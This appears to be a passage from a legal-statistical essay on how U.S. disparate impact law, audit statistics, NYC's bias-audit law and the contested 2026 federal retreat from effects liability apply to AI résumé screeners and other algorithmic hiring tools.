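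*Hazelwood* also shows how the choice of pool can decide a case. A suburban St. Louis school district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with all teachers in the county and the city, 15.4% of whom were Black. The expected number of Black hires was therefore about 62, and the shortfall was 6.5 standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, whose schools were making special efforts to hire Black teachers. Without the city, 5.7% of teachers were Black, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was 1.7 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which pool was right.

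For a résumé screener, the natural pool is the people whose applications reached it, but changes in who applies can shift the impact ratio even when the tool stays the same. Suppose the employer recruits 250 more applicants from group B, many of them new graduates, and the tool selects 25 of them. Group B's selection rate falls from 15% to 13.3%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.67. A claimant who wants to show that the tool caused the gap would do better to compare applicants who meet the job's basic requirements.

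To compare two groups of applicants, courts and statisticians use a version of the formula that allows for chance in both groups:

z = (r_A − r_B) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two selection rates, r is the rate for everyone together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. The screener selected 175 of 1,000 people, so r is 17.5% and z is 0.05 / 0.024, or about 2.08. If the tool gave both groups the same chance, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of samples. The probability that the tool is fair is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common unfair tools are.

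The table applies the formula to pools of different sizes. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% and 15% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.38 |
| 500 | 20% and 15% | 0.75 | 2.08 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 20% and 19.5% | 0.975 | 2.81 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

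With 100 applicants per group, the tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the data are also compatible with a substantial advantage for group B. With 100,000, it passes the rule easily, yet the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only the middle case fails both tests, and it does so narrowly. If the tool had selected one more person from group B, z would have been 1.99, and a court that treated two standard deviations as a strict cut-off would have reached the opposite result.

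### Can a real disparity be too small?

In the case with 100,000 applicants per group, the disparity is probably real but only half a percentage point. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether such a gap is enough. Tobia contrasts two decisions in *Disparate Statistics*. The Fifth Circuit dismissed a 4.5% difference as trivial in *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), but the First Circuit found a prima facie case in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) with a difference of about one percentage point.

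*Jones* concerned a drug test for police officers. About 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with about 0.3% of white officers' tests. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, well above four-fifths, but a Black officer was more than four times as likely to fail and risk losing the job.

Tobia cites a count in which three circuits oppose requiring "practical significance", six endorse the requirement, and three have no clear precedent. Tobia suspects that the split is narrower, because judges use the phrase both for whether the evidence justifies confidence that a disparity exists and for whether the disparity is large enough to matter legally. Tobia accepts the question about confidence but argues that size should not matter at the first step, because the statute sets no minimum. Size would matter later, when the employer tries to justify the practice.

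On this view, the employer should at least give an explanation to the 500 people in group B who lost out in the largest example. But Raghavan and Kim point out that, with enough data, a statistical test will detect small and idiosyncratic differences in almost any selection process, and some of these may not deserve legal action. If every large employer had to justify every tool, the first step would no longer filter out any claims against them. Raghavan and Kim favour the approach of courts that weigh the size of the gap together with its statistical significance, and they recommend the same for algorithms.

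### The paired test

A paired test needs a different calculation, because each résumé appears under both names. Résumés with the same result under both names provide no information about the direction of a name effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the changed decisions. If b résumés pass only under the group A name and c pass only under the group B name, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the screener this is (60 − 35) / √95, or about 2.56. If the names made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

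The same data look harmless under the other measures. If another 150 résumés passed under both names, the tool selected 21% of the résumés under group A names and 18.5% under group B names, for an impact ratio of 0.88. An auditor who ignored the pairing and used the formula for two separate groups would get a z of only 1.40. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between strong and weak résumés.

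A tool can also fail the comparison of applicant pools and pass the paired test. Suppose it marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common in group B. Group B's selection rate drops to 15%, but changing the names on the résumés has no effect. These results would support a disparate impact claim but provide no evidence of disparate treatment.

The opposite can happen if group B's applicants are better qualified. Suppose the tool would select 22.5% of them if it ignored names, but a name penalty of 2.5 percentage points reduces this to 20%, the same as group A's rate. The impact ratio is then 1, but the paired test still detects the penalty. An auditor who reports only one of the tests may therefore miss the problem the other was designed to detect.

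### When the auditor can ask without limit

An employer's records cover a fixed number of applicants, but an auditor can keep generating decisions from a model. For a gap of a given size, the z-score grows with the square root of the number of cases, so even a tiny gap eventually becomes statistically significant. If the selection rate is about 20%, a gap of half a percentage point reaches two standard deviations with roughly 51,000 applicants per group, and a gap of a tenth of a percentage point does so with about 1.3 million. Two sets of names will rarely have exactly the same effect on a model, so an auditor who runs enough cases will nearly always find a significant difference.

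One remedy is an equivalence test, in which the auditor decides beforehand the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In their 2026 audit, Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps published in an earlier study of charitable aid as margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, their results put the rating gap for Black names within 0.084 points and any ranking penalty below its margin, which ruled out effects as large as the published ones. But those margins came from another experiment, not from a judgement about how much disadvantage an applicant should have to accept. For a hiring tool, an auditor might instead choose a margin of one percentage point and explain how many people that would affect.

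Repeated answers are also not independent. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons in the paired test came from only 20 résumés, each of which the auditor ran 50 times under each name. The model may react to a name in much the same way whenever it sees a particular résumé. If ρ is the correlation between repeated results for one résumé and m is the number of repeats, the variance is larger than the simple formula assumes by a factor of

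1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 25.5. The 1,000 comparisons then carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and z falls from 2.56 to about 0.5. The auditor can avoid this mistake by averaging the repeats for each résumé to get one difference between the names, then testing those 20 differences. Finding out whether the result holds for other résumés requires testing more of them, because extra runs only make the measurement of those 20 more precise.

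The same applies to names. Vohra and Ravikiran used a statistical model that allowed each profile and each name to have its own effect, and they repeated the analysis leaving out each one in turn. They still list their small number of base profiles as a limitation, despite the large number of requests.

Finally, an auditor who makes many comparisons will get false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 36 independent comparisons of a completely fair model have an 84% chance of producing at least one significant result. Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the comparisons from the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) to the largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank. If only one of the 36 shows an effect, its p-value must be below 0.0014 instead of 0.05. The small rating advantage for Black names that failed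 their correction would have narrowly passed the two-standard-deviation test on its own. The résumé screener's z of 2.08 would fail the correction if it were the strongest of 36 results.

A vendor could abuse corrections of this kind by adding dozens of comparisons in which nobody expected a difference, in order to hide a real disparity. The best protection is to write down the main comparison before collecting any data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and to treat everything else as exploratory. A claimant's lawyer who searches through many tools, jobs and groups before choosing what to sue over should have to disclose the search.

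### New York City's audits

New York City has tried to make the impact ratio a routine public measure. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so the audit should detect a tool that penalises only Black men.

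If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This makes different tools easier to compare, but few employers interview half their applicants. A tool could place equal shares of two groups above the median and still give nearly all the top scores to one of them. Raghavan and Kim describe the same weakness in any test that depends on a cut-off, and add that such tests are a poor fit for systems that write descriptions of candidates.

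The law sets no passing mark and requires neither a significance test nor a paired test. A published summary would show the screener's ratio as 0.75 whether it came from 200 applicants or 1,000, so readers would have to work out the uncertainty from the applicant numbers. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which gives larger samples but may hide a problem at one of them.

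Few employers have published audits. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

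The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors had found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they do not know the employer used it.

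### The planned withdrawal of the Guidelines

The EEOC is trying to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, but it does not appear to have published a final rule by early December 2026. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two planned rules. One would remove the Guidelines' interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule. The other would end the duty to keep records showing a selection procedure's effects by race and sex.

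The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency projected a final interpretive rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The record-keeping change was at an earlier stage in July and still had to go through public comment. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported in June that the White House's regulatory office had just extended its approval of the existing record-keeping requirements.

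The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional. NT Lakis (2026), an employment law firm, noted that the EEOC's version was still valid for private employers. The Labor Department's office for federal contractors has also proposed to rescind its copy. Seyfarth says this would not affect how other agencies use theirs.

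Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the agencies' rule of thumb, but not section 703(k) or the Supreme Court's standard-deviation test. Losing the records could matter more to auditors than losing the threshold, since nobody can calculate a group's selection rate without knowing who applied. The Guidelines currently let agencies infer an adverse impact when an employer has kept no data and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labour market. SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial psychologists, opposes the withdrawal and wants a modernised replacement if it goes ahead. Its main concern is the part of the Guidelines that explains how an employer can show that a test measures what the job requires.

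## What can justify a disparity?

Once a claimant has shown a disparity, the case depends on whether the employer can prove business necessity and, if so, whether the claimant can point to a less discriminatory alternative. Alternatives matter more for AI than they did for written exams, because developers can often produce many models that are about equally accurate but affect protected groups differently.

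### From *Albemarle* to the 1991 Act

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the three steps of a disparate impact case in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. It then let Black workers transfer into those jobs if they passed two general ability tests, but few passed. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests predicted good work. He spent half a day at the mill and left its managers to run the study, which compared the test scores of 105 employees, four of them Black, with their supervisors' rankings.

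The Court rejected the study. One test correlated significantly with the rankings in only three of eight lines of work. The supervisors had ranked people by who "did a better job", so nobody could tell what qualities they had in mind. The study also covered mostly senior jobs, although the company used the tests on new applicants.

Fourteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made the defence much easier. Nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs at two companies' Alaskan salmon canneries, and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. The Court ruled five to four for the companies. Congress reversed much of that ruling in 1991, and Hart (2011) recalls in *From Wards Cove to Ricci* that people hailed the new provisions as a victory for civil rights claimants.

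| | *Albemarle* (1975) | *Wards Cove* (1989) | 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show | The test is job-related | The practice serves legitimate goals "in a significant way" | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Who must persuade the court of this | Employer | Claimant, once the employer has produced some evidence | Employer |
| What counts as an alternative | It also serves the employer's legitimate interest, without a similar racial effect | It is equally effective, taking cost into account | Whatever counted on 4 June 1989 |
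| Who must prove the alternative | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant |

The burden of persuasion decides close cases. If the evidence on whether a résumé screener predicts good work is evenly balanced, the employer loses this step today but would have won it under *Wards Cove*.

The 1991 Act does not define "business necessity". It refers to *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court used that phrase but also required only a "manifest relationship" to the job. Courts can therefore still disagree about how strict the standard is, and the Justice Department now argues for a more lenient one.

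The date in the table is the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) points out that the law on alternatives was already unclear then. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective, but she did not have a majority. Some lower courts have since required equal effectiveness, while the EEOC has suggested that a "comparably effective" alternative is enough.

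### Showing that scores predict performance

Employers usually defend a test by validating it, which means gathering evidence that it measures or predicts what the job requires. An employer could validate a résumé screener by running its current employees' original applications through the tool, with the same model and prompt it uses for applicants. It would then compare the scores with those employees' later performance. *Albemarle* suggests defining good performance in advance, studying the job the applicants want, and being wary of a study controlled by a party to the lawsuit. Similar caution applies to a vendor's study of its own product.

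The employer only sees the performance of people it hired, so if the screener wrongly rejects good applicants from group B, those mistakes do not appear in the data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Older hiring algorithms often learned from records of successful employees, which provided at least some evidence that they could predict success. A general language model usually comes without such evidence, so an employer that uses one has none to present in court until it runs a study.

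### When the target is biased

Accurate prediction may not justify a disparity if the outcome a model predicts is itself biased. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst warned that courts might accept a model as a business necessity because it predicts job outcomes, even if its correlations reflect past prejudice. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Kim argued that employers should have to show that a model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, which includes showing that errors or bias in the data do not drive its results.

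Prince and Schwarcz share the concern. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* quotes their argument that companies will usually find it easy to show necessity, because a proxy for a protected trait helps the model predict the target it was built to optimise.

Suppose an employer has 100 workers from each of two groups, and 60 in each group are good at the job. Supervisors recognise all 60 in group A but only 45 in group B. A model that predicts the supervisors' ratings perfectly would select 60 people from group A and 45 from group B, giving it an impact ratio of 0.75 and a measured accuracy of 100%. A model that classified every worker correctly would select 60 from each group, but it would disagree with the ratings on 15 of the 200 people, so its measured accuracy would be only 92.5%. The employer could then reject the fairer model because it appears less accurate.

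Black and colleagues, who include Barocas and Kim, make the same point about incorrect labels. Claimants can raise it in court under *Albemarle*. Under the EEOC guidelines that the Court relied on, employers were supposed to examine supervisors' ratings for possible bias. An employer that validates a model against ratings therefore has to be ready to defend the ratings too. Sales figures or error rates may be more objective, but they can also be biased, for example if managers gave group A the best sales territories.

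### A model with no single job

Title VII requires a practice to be job-related "for the position in question", and *Griggs* required a test to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A general-purpose model isn't tied to a position until someone uses it to hire for one. Its developer may be able to show that it writes good code and passes law exams, but this is much like Duke Power's belief, in *Griggs*, that its tests would raise the general quality of its workforce.

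Necessity must therefore mean that an employer needs such a model, with a particular prompt and pass mark, to fill a particular job. Suppose a vendor validates its screener for call-centre staff and a hospital uses it to choose nurses. Under the guidelines in *Albemarle*, the vendor's evidence would apply to nurses only if there were no significant differences between the two jobs, and there plainly are. A new version of the model would also need testing, because it may score the same people differently.

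A hospital could make its defence easier by giving the model a narrower task, such as checking whether each applicant has a nursing licence. The job requires a licence, and the hospital can test whether the model reads résumés correctly. The requirement can justify a gap that arises because fewer applicants from group B have a licence, but not one that arises because the model overlooks valid licences from certain countries.

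To justify a disparity, according to Black and colleagues, a housing provider must show that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, while a lender must show that its practice meets a legitimate business need. Both standards concern what a particular business does with the model, so a developer's claim that the model is generally useful would not satisfy them.

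### Equally accurate models with different disparities

An employer that has validated its tool is often wrong to argue that accuracy requires the disparity, because another model can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well. One model wrongly accepts 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women, so it selects 70 men and 30 women. Another wrongly accepts 10 men and 10 women and wrongly rejects the same number of each, so it selects 50 men and 50 women. Both models are right about 80% of the applicants and select 100 people, but the impact ratio is 0.43 for the first and 1 for the second.

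Models with about the same overall accuracy can select different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises because many of developers' choices, such as which features to include and which records to train on, change whom a model selects but barely change its overall accuracy.

Laufer and colleagues worked out when accuracy does force a disparity. They define a model's utility as

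U = TPR − λ × FPR

TPR is the share of suitable applicants the model selects, FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects, and λ is how much the employer wants to avoid unsuitable hires. Suppose a larger share of group 1 than of group 2 is suitable. An alternative with no disparity and at least the same utility then exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

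Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group that are suitable. If each group has 500 applicants, 30% of the first group and 20% of the second are suitable, and λ is 1, the threshold is about 0.93. A tool that selects 70% of suitable applicants and 10% of the rest has a utility of 0.60, which is below the threshold, so its owner could not claim that the difference in suitability between the groups makes a disparity unavoidable.

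This result is weaker than it sounds because it covers every possible way of sorting the applicants, including ways that only someone who already knew how each person would perform could find. To see what developers can achieve in practice, Laufer and colleagues repeatedly retrained three common types of model to predict which people earn more than $50,000. They changed only the random sample of training data or the random seed, a number that sets the model's random choices. Picking the least unequal of 100 versions reduced the gap in selection rates on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average version.

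Utility rose slightly for one type of model and fell significantly for another. The search did not significantly reduce the gap on a smaller set of German credit records, where it was already small. Less discriminatory models are therefore often available, but a search that takes little compute does not always find one.

These experiments used small prediction models. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues provides a hint about language models, since the racial gap was several times larger in some models than in others and an employer could choose one with a smaller gap. The audit did not measure which models picked better workers, so it does not show that the models with smaller gaps would serve an employer equally well.

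### Defining an alternative

Laufer and colleagues show that a claimant can almost always produce a model with better numbers, and that doing so may prove nothing. For example, a claimant could write a rule that accepts everyone in the employer's old data who turned out to be suitable, and then selects equal shares of both groups from the people who applied later. The rule would look perfectly accurate on the old data and perfectly equal on the later applicants, but it would be useless for judging new applicants.

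Real models can overfit, a milder form of the same fault, by learning the quirks of their data too closely. Developers guard against this by testing a model on data kept out of training. In a lawsuit, however, the claimant may already have seen all the data, leaving none for such a test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that one can reasonably project to be at least as accurate, with a significantly lower disparity. A court would have to consider the model's complexity and how its designer chose it, as well as its scores. It could also ask a neutral expert to hold back some records before the claimant starts work.

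Another problem is that evidence of a fairer model may emerge only after the employer has chosen. Suppose two models look identical in testing, the employer picks one at random, and after a year of real applicants the other proves to have a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court deciding whether the employer did something wrong should use only the data available before the choice. A court deciding what the employer should do next would want all the data. They leave this tension unresolved, but the requirement that an employer "refuses" the alternative may help. If an auditor sends the employer evidence that the other model is fairer and the employer keeps its current one anyway, the claimant can challenge that refusal and does not need to challenge the original choice.

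### A duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that employers, lenders and landlords should have to search for less discriminatory models before using one with a disparate impact. In their view, a company cannot call its model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate, so they could record each version's disparity at the same time. Claimants usually lack the data, money and expertise to search for alternative models themselves.

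The proposal has some legal support. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and several other courts followed. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validation, although the EEOC now plans to withdraw them. As recently as 2006, in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.*, a court treated the absence of alternatives as part of what the employer had to prove.

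The main obstacle is the text of Title VII, which deals with alternatives in a separate clause and makes the claimant prove them. Black and colleagues answer that the law can require a defendant to show that it searched reasonably without requiring proof that no alternative exists, and they would still let the claimant identify one that the search missed. Their case is stronger as a proposal for new rules than as a description of current law. It also depends on their claim that choosing a model for its effects on racial groups is not itself disparate treatment.

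A duty to search would need a sensible stopping point. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a firm with full information about the applicants can efficiently get very close. Laufer and colleagues also warn against punishing firms for every fairer model the firms tested and rejected. In the income experiments, the model that looked least unequal in testing was also the least unequal on new data in only 30% to 73% of searches, so even a firm that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be better. Black and colleagues would treat a rejected model as possible evidence against the firm, so a court should ask what the firm knew at the time.

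Such a search ended in disagreement at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to approve loans. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried different combinations of inputs and settings. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's. Several alternatives with smaller disparities met this test.

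Black and colleagues report that Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The work had taken nearly two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. The monitor's search shows that alternatives can exist in a commercial system, but litigants would probably have the same dispute over what "equally accurate" means.

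### What an outside auditor can prove

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that a claimant could use without access to a company's model. It estimates whether a better model exists without building one, which takes fewer resources than training a rival from scratch. The method uses the Pareto frontier, the set of models whose disparity can't be reduced without making their predictions worse. If the company's model is far from this frontier, a less discriminatory alternative should exist.

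Finding the frontier directly would require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for it that has roughly this form:

lowest prediction error = B(N, D) + f(Δ)

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions. Making the model larger or adding data changes only B, which moves the whole curve down. The shape of the curve, f, depends on the problem and not on the model's size. An auditor can therefore learn the shape from small models and predict the frontier for a large one:

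1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the company's training data, and estimates of the model's size and the total amount of training data.
2. Train several small models, penalising the disparity by a different amount in each.
3. Fit the formula's seven constants to the best of these models. As few as seven models could be enough.
4. Insert the size of the company's model and its amount of training data, and measure how far that model is from the predicted curve.

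The method worked fairly well on 10,000 artificial records, even when the data violated one of the formula's assumptions. But Cen and colleagues did not test it on real hiring or lending data, and they varied only the size of the models, not the amount of data. They call the method conservative because the best models an auditor trains are usually worse than the best possible ones. However, several sets of constants can fit the same results, so a company's expert could argue for a set that puts the company's model closer to the frontier.

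A large distance would be evidence that an alternative exists, but it would not identify one the employer could adopt. Cen and colleagues accept that a court might find this evidence insufficient, but suggest that a claimant could still use it to request access to the company's model and data. An alternative could exist even if the distance were small, since the employer could also redefine the target, collect better data or stop using a model.

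The method also suits a purpose-built prediction model better than a general language model with a hiring prompt. A language model is trained mostly on ordinary text, so an auditor can infer little from its size or the amount of that text about how well it could predict job performance. An auditor of such a tool might do better to test specific changes, such as deleting the instruction about employment gaps in the earlier example. If the change reduces the disparity and the employer's records show that the revised tool picks equally good workers, the auditor has a concrete alternative. A competing product with a smaller disparity could also serve as an alternative.

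### Cost and side effects

An employer might accept that a fairer alternative exists but object to its cost, and courts have given this argument some weight. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), the court counted the high cost of a new procedure against the claimants' alternative, especially since it was unclear whether the procedure would reduce the disparity. But in the earlier *Lorillard* case, the court said that some extra administrative expense is acceptable and that "avoidance of the expense is not a business purpose" that can justify an unlawful practice. Black and colleagues argue that money already spent on a model should not count, and that a company should accept higher costs when the disparity is larger.

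For language models, whether cost can justify a disparity depends on the alternative. Changing a prompt or switching to another model may cost very little. Having recruiters read 50,000 applications by hand could be expensive enough to justify an employer's refusal to do it. Retraining a large model is also expensive, but an employer would rarely have to do it, so the developer's costs are a weak defence for the employer.

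A developer could also argue that removing the preference would make the model less safe or less useful. Safety can justify a disparity. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that safety and efficiency supported a transit agency's refusal to employ people who took methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. The argument is also plausible for AI because training can have unexpected effects. For example, Fulay and colleagues found that training for truth produced a left-leaning preference.

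An employer that relied on such a side effect would have to show that the benefit matters for the job and that there is no reasonable way to keep it without the disparity. Training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb does little to help a tool rank accountants. Editing a model's internal representations, as Karvonen and Marks did, is one way to shrink the gaps. A developer that rejected a similar method would need measurements of how much it harmed the model's other abilities, because a general warning about side effects would not meet the burden of persuasion.

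### Unequal values for lives

None of these defences could justify a model that values one group's lives above another's. If the preference affects a decision because of a person's race or sex, the claim is closer to disparate treatment, and business necessity is not a defence to that. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin when that is a genuine qualification for the job, but makes no such exception for race.

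The defences also fail by their own standards. A screening score can be accurate because it predicts job performance, but no outcome could show that ten American lives are worth one Japanese life. The cost of retraining might explain why a developer takes time to remove the preference, but it does not give a hospital or an employer a reason to act on it. If honesty or safety training produced the preference by accident, the benefit would come from the training, not from the unequal values.

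A hospital that gives a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to survive may treat fewer people from a group with poorer health. It could defend this neutral rule by showing that it saves more lives, and a critic could propose another rule that saves as many with a smaller disparity. The hospital could not use the same defence for a model that gave two patients with the same chance of survival different priority because of their race.

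## Is liability for effects alone lawful, and where does it still apply?

Liability for effects alone is still lawful in the United States, but the federal government has mostly stopped enforcing it and argues that the usual version is unconstitutional. Private claimants can still sue under Title VII, and many states have similar laws. In Britain and the European Union, the right to bring claims based on effects is settled law.

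### From *Washington v. Davis* to *Inclusive Communities*

The Constitution itself does not forbid unequal effects. In the 1970s the police department in Washington, D.C. screened recruits with a written test of verbal skills, which a disproportionate number of Black applicants failed. FindLaw recounts that two of them sued and won in the appeals court, which held that unequal effects alone could violate the Constitution. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), holding that a neutral law or official act violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose.

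Congress could still ban unjustified effects by statute, and the Court had already read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act that way in *Griggs*. Title VI of the same Act covers organisations that receive federal money, and federal agencies had written regulations under it against practices with discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that Title VI, unlike Title VII, bans only intentional discrimination. It also held that private people cannot sue to enforce the regulations on effects, which left enforcement to federal agencies alone. The Court assumed the regulations were valid but noted their "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions.

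Justice Scalia raised a deeper objection in a separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), arguing that disparate impact law pushes employers to make decisions by race so that their results are equal across racial groups. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not require employers to do so either. He predicted that the Court would have to settle the conflict "sooner or later".

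The Supreme Court came close to the question of whether liability for effects alone is constitutional in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit accused a state agency of directing tax credits for low-income housing to mostly Black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory effects, but it set limits. A statistical disparity is not enough by itself. Claimants must show that the defendant's policy caused it, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interests their policies serve. The Court warned that without these limits, defendants might adopt racial quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

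Both sides of the current dispute rely on this decision. The Court upheld liability for effects, but it also treated the limits on that liability as a way to avoid a constitutional problem.

### The opinion of 9 June 2026

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets them. The answer was no, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office gives legal advice to the executive branch. Its argument has four steps:

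1. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure anyone else to do so.
2. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others.
3. An employer who could be liable for any such effect has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. The office's main example is New Haven, the city in *Ricci*, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.
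4. Liability for effects alone therefore pushes employers into the discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

The office proposes reading the statute in a way that avoids the constitutional problem, as lawyers try to do when the words allow, rather than concluding that the doctrine must be abandoned. Under this reading, a disparity is only a tool for exposing intentional discrimination. Claimants would not have to prove what anyone was thinking, but the circumstances would have to show a significant likelihood that the employer discriminated on purpose. The office adds three limits it considers essential, on business necessity, causation and alternatives.

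### The three limits and the words of the statute

Under the first limit, an employer can prove business necessity just by showing that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job.

That list includes both kinds of requirement that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office answers that Duke Power's history, including its segregated jobs, showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is a fair reading of the history, but the Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against it.

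The statute's wording also conflicts with the office's position. Section 703(k) requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related for the position in question, which under Title VII's definitions includes persuading the court. A presumption would relieve the employer of that burden. As an example of such proof, the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, describes an employer showing that a practice predicts who will do the job well. *Griggs* already allowed businesses to hire based on performance, though the acting attorney general said when the Justice Department released the opinion that it would let them do so. The opinion would change whether an employer has to show that its test measures anything related to performance.

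The office has better support for its second limit, strict causation, because section 703(k) already requires claimants to tie the disparity to a particular practice. But the office wants claimants to set out specific facts about causation when they file suit, before they can demand the employer's documents. It also does not discuss the exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated, which a claimant challenging a language model would often need.

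Under the third limit, the claimant must offer an alternative that is equally effective, including in its cost and other burdens, and the employer wins if the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The statute does not contain the words "equally effective", which the office adds in square brackets when quoting it. The office cites *Wards Cove* for them, but the 1991 Act restored the law as it stood before that decision. The office's best support in that earlier law is Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson*, which lacked a majority.

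Two other provisions from 1991 treat disparate impact and intentional discrimination as different wrongs. One makes business necessity a defence only to disparate impact. The other allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, but expressly excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. The office could reply that a likelihood of intent is less than proof of it and deserves a milder remedy. But section 703(k) lists in some detail what a claimant must show, and does not include intent.

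### The reply, and a critic from the other side

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson responded to the office in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the statute expressly includes the standard and that the standard is fully consistent with equal protection. They also argue that the office wrongly describes the doctrine as a demand for racial proportionality and has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

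Title VII's text supports them on proportionality. An employer with very unequal results wins if its practice is necessary and nobody can show a better one, and Title VII does not require employers to give preferences to correct an imbalance. They are also right that the evidence is thin, since the office describes New Haven's decision but gives no data on how many employers react that way. The Supreme Court also held that New Haven discriminated by throwing out the exam, so employers already face a penalty for overreacting. An employer caught between two kinds of lawsuit may still feel the pressure that Scalia described.

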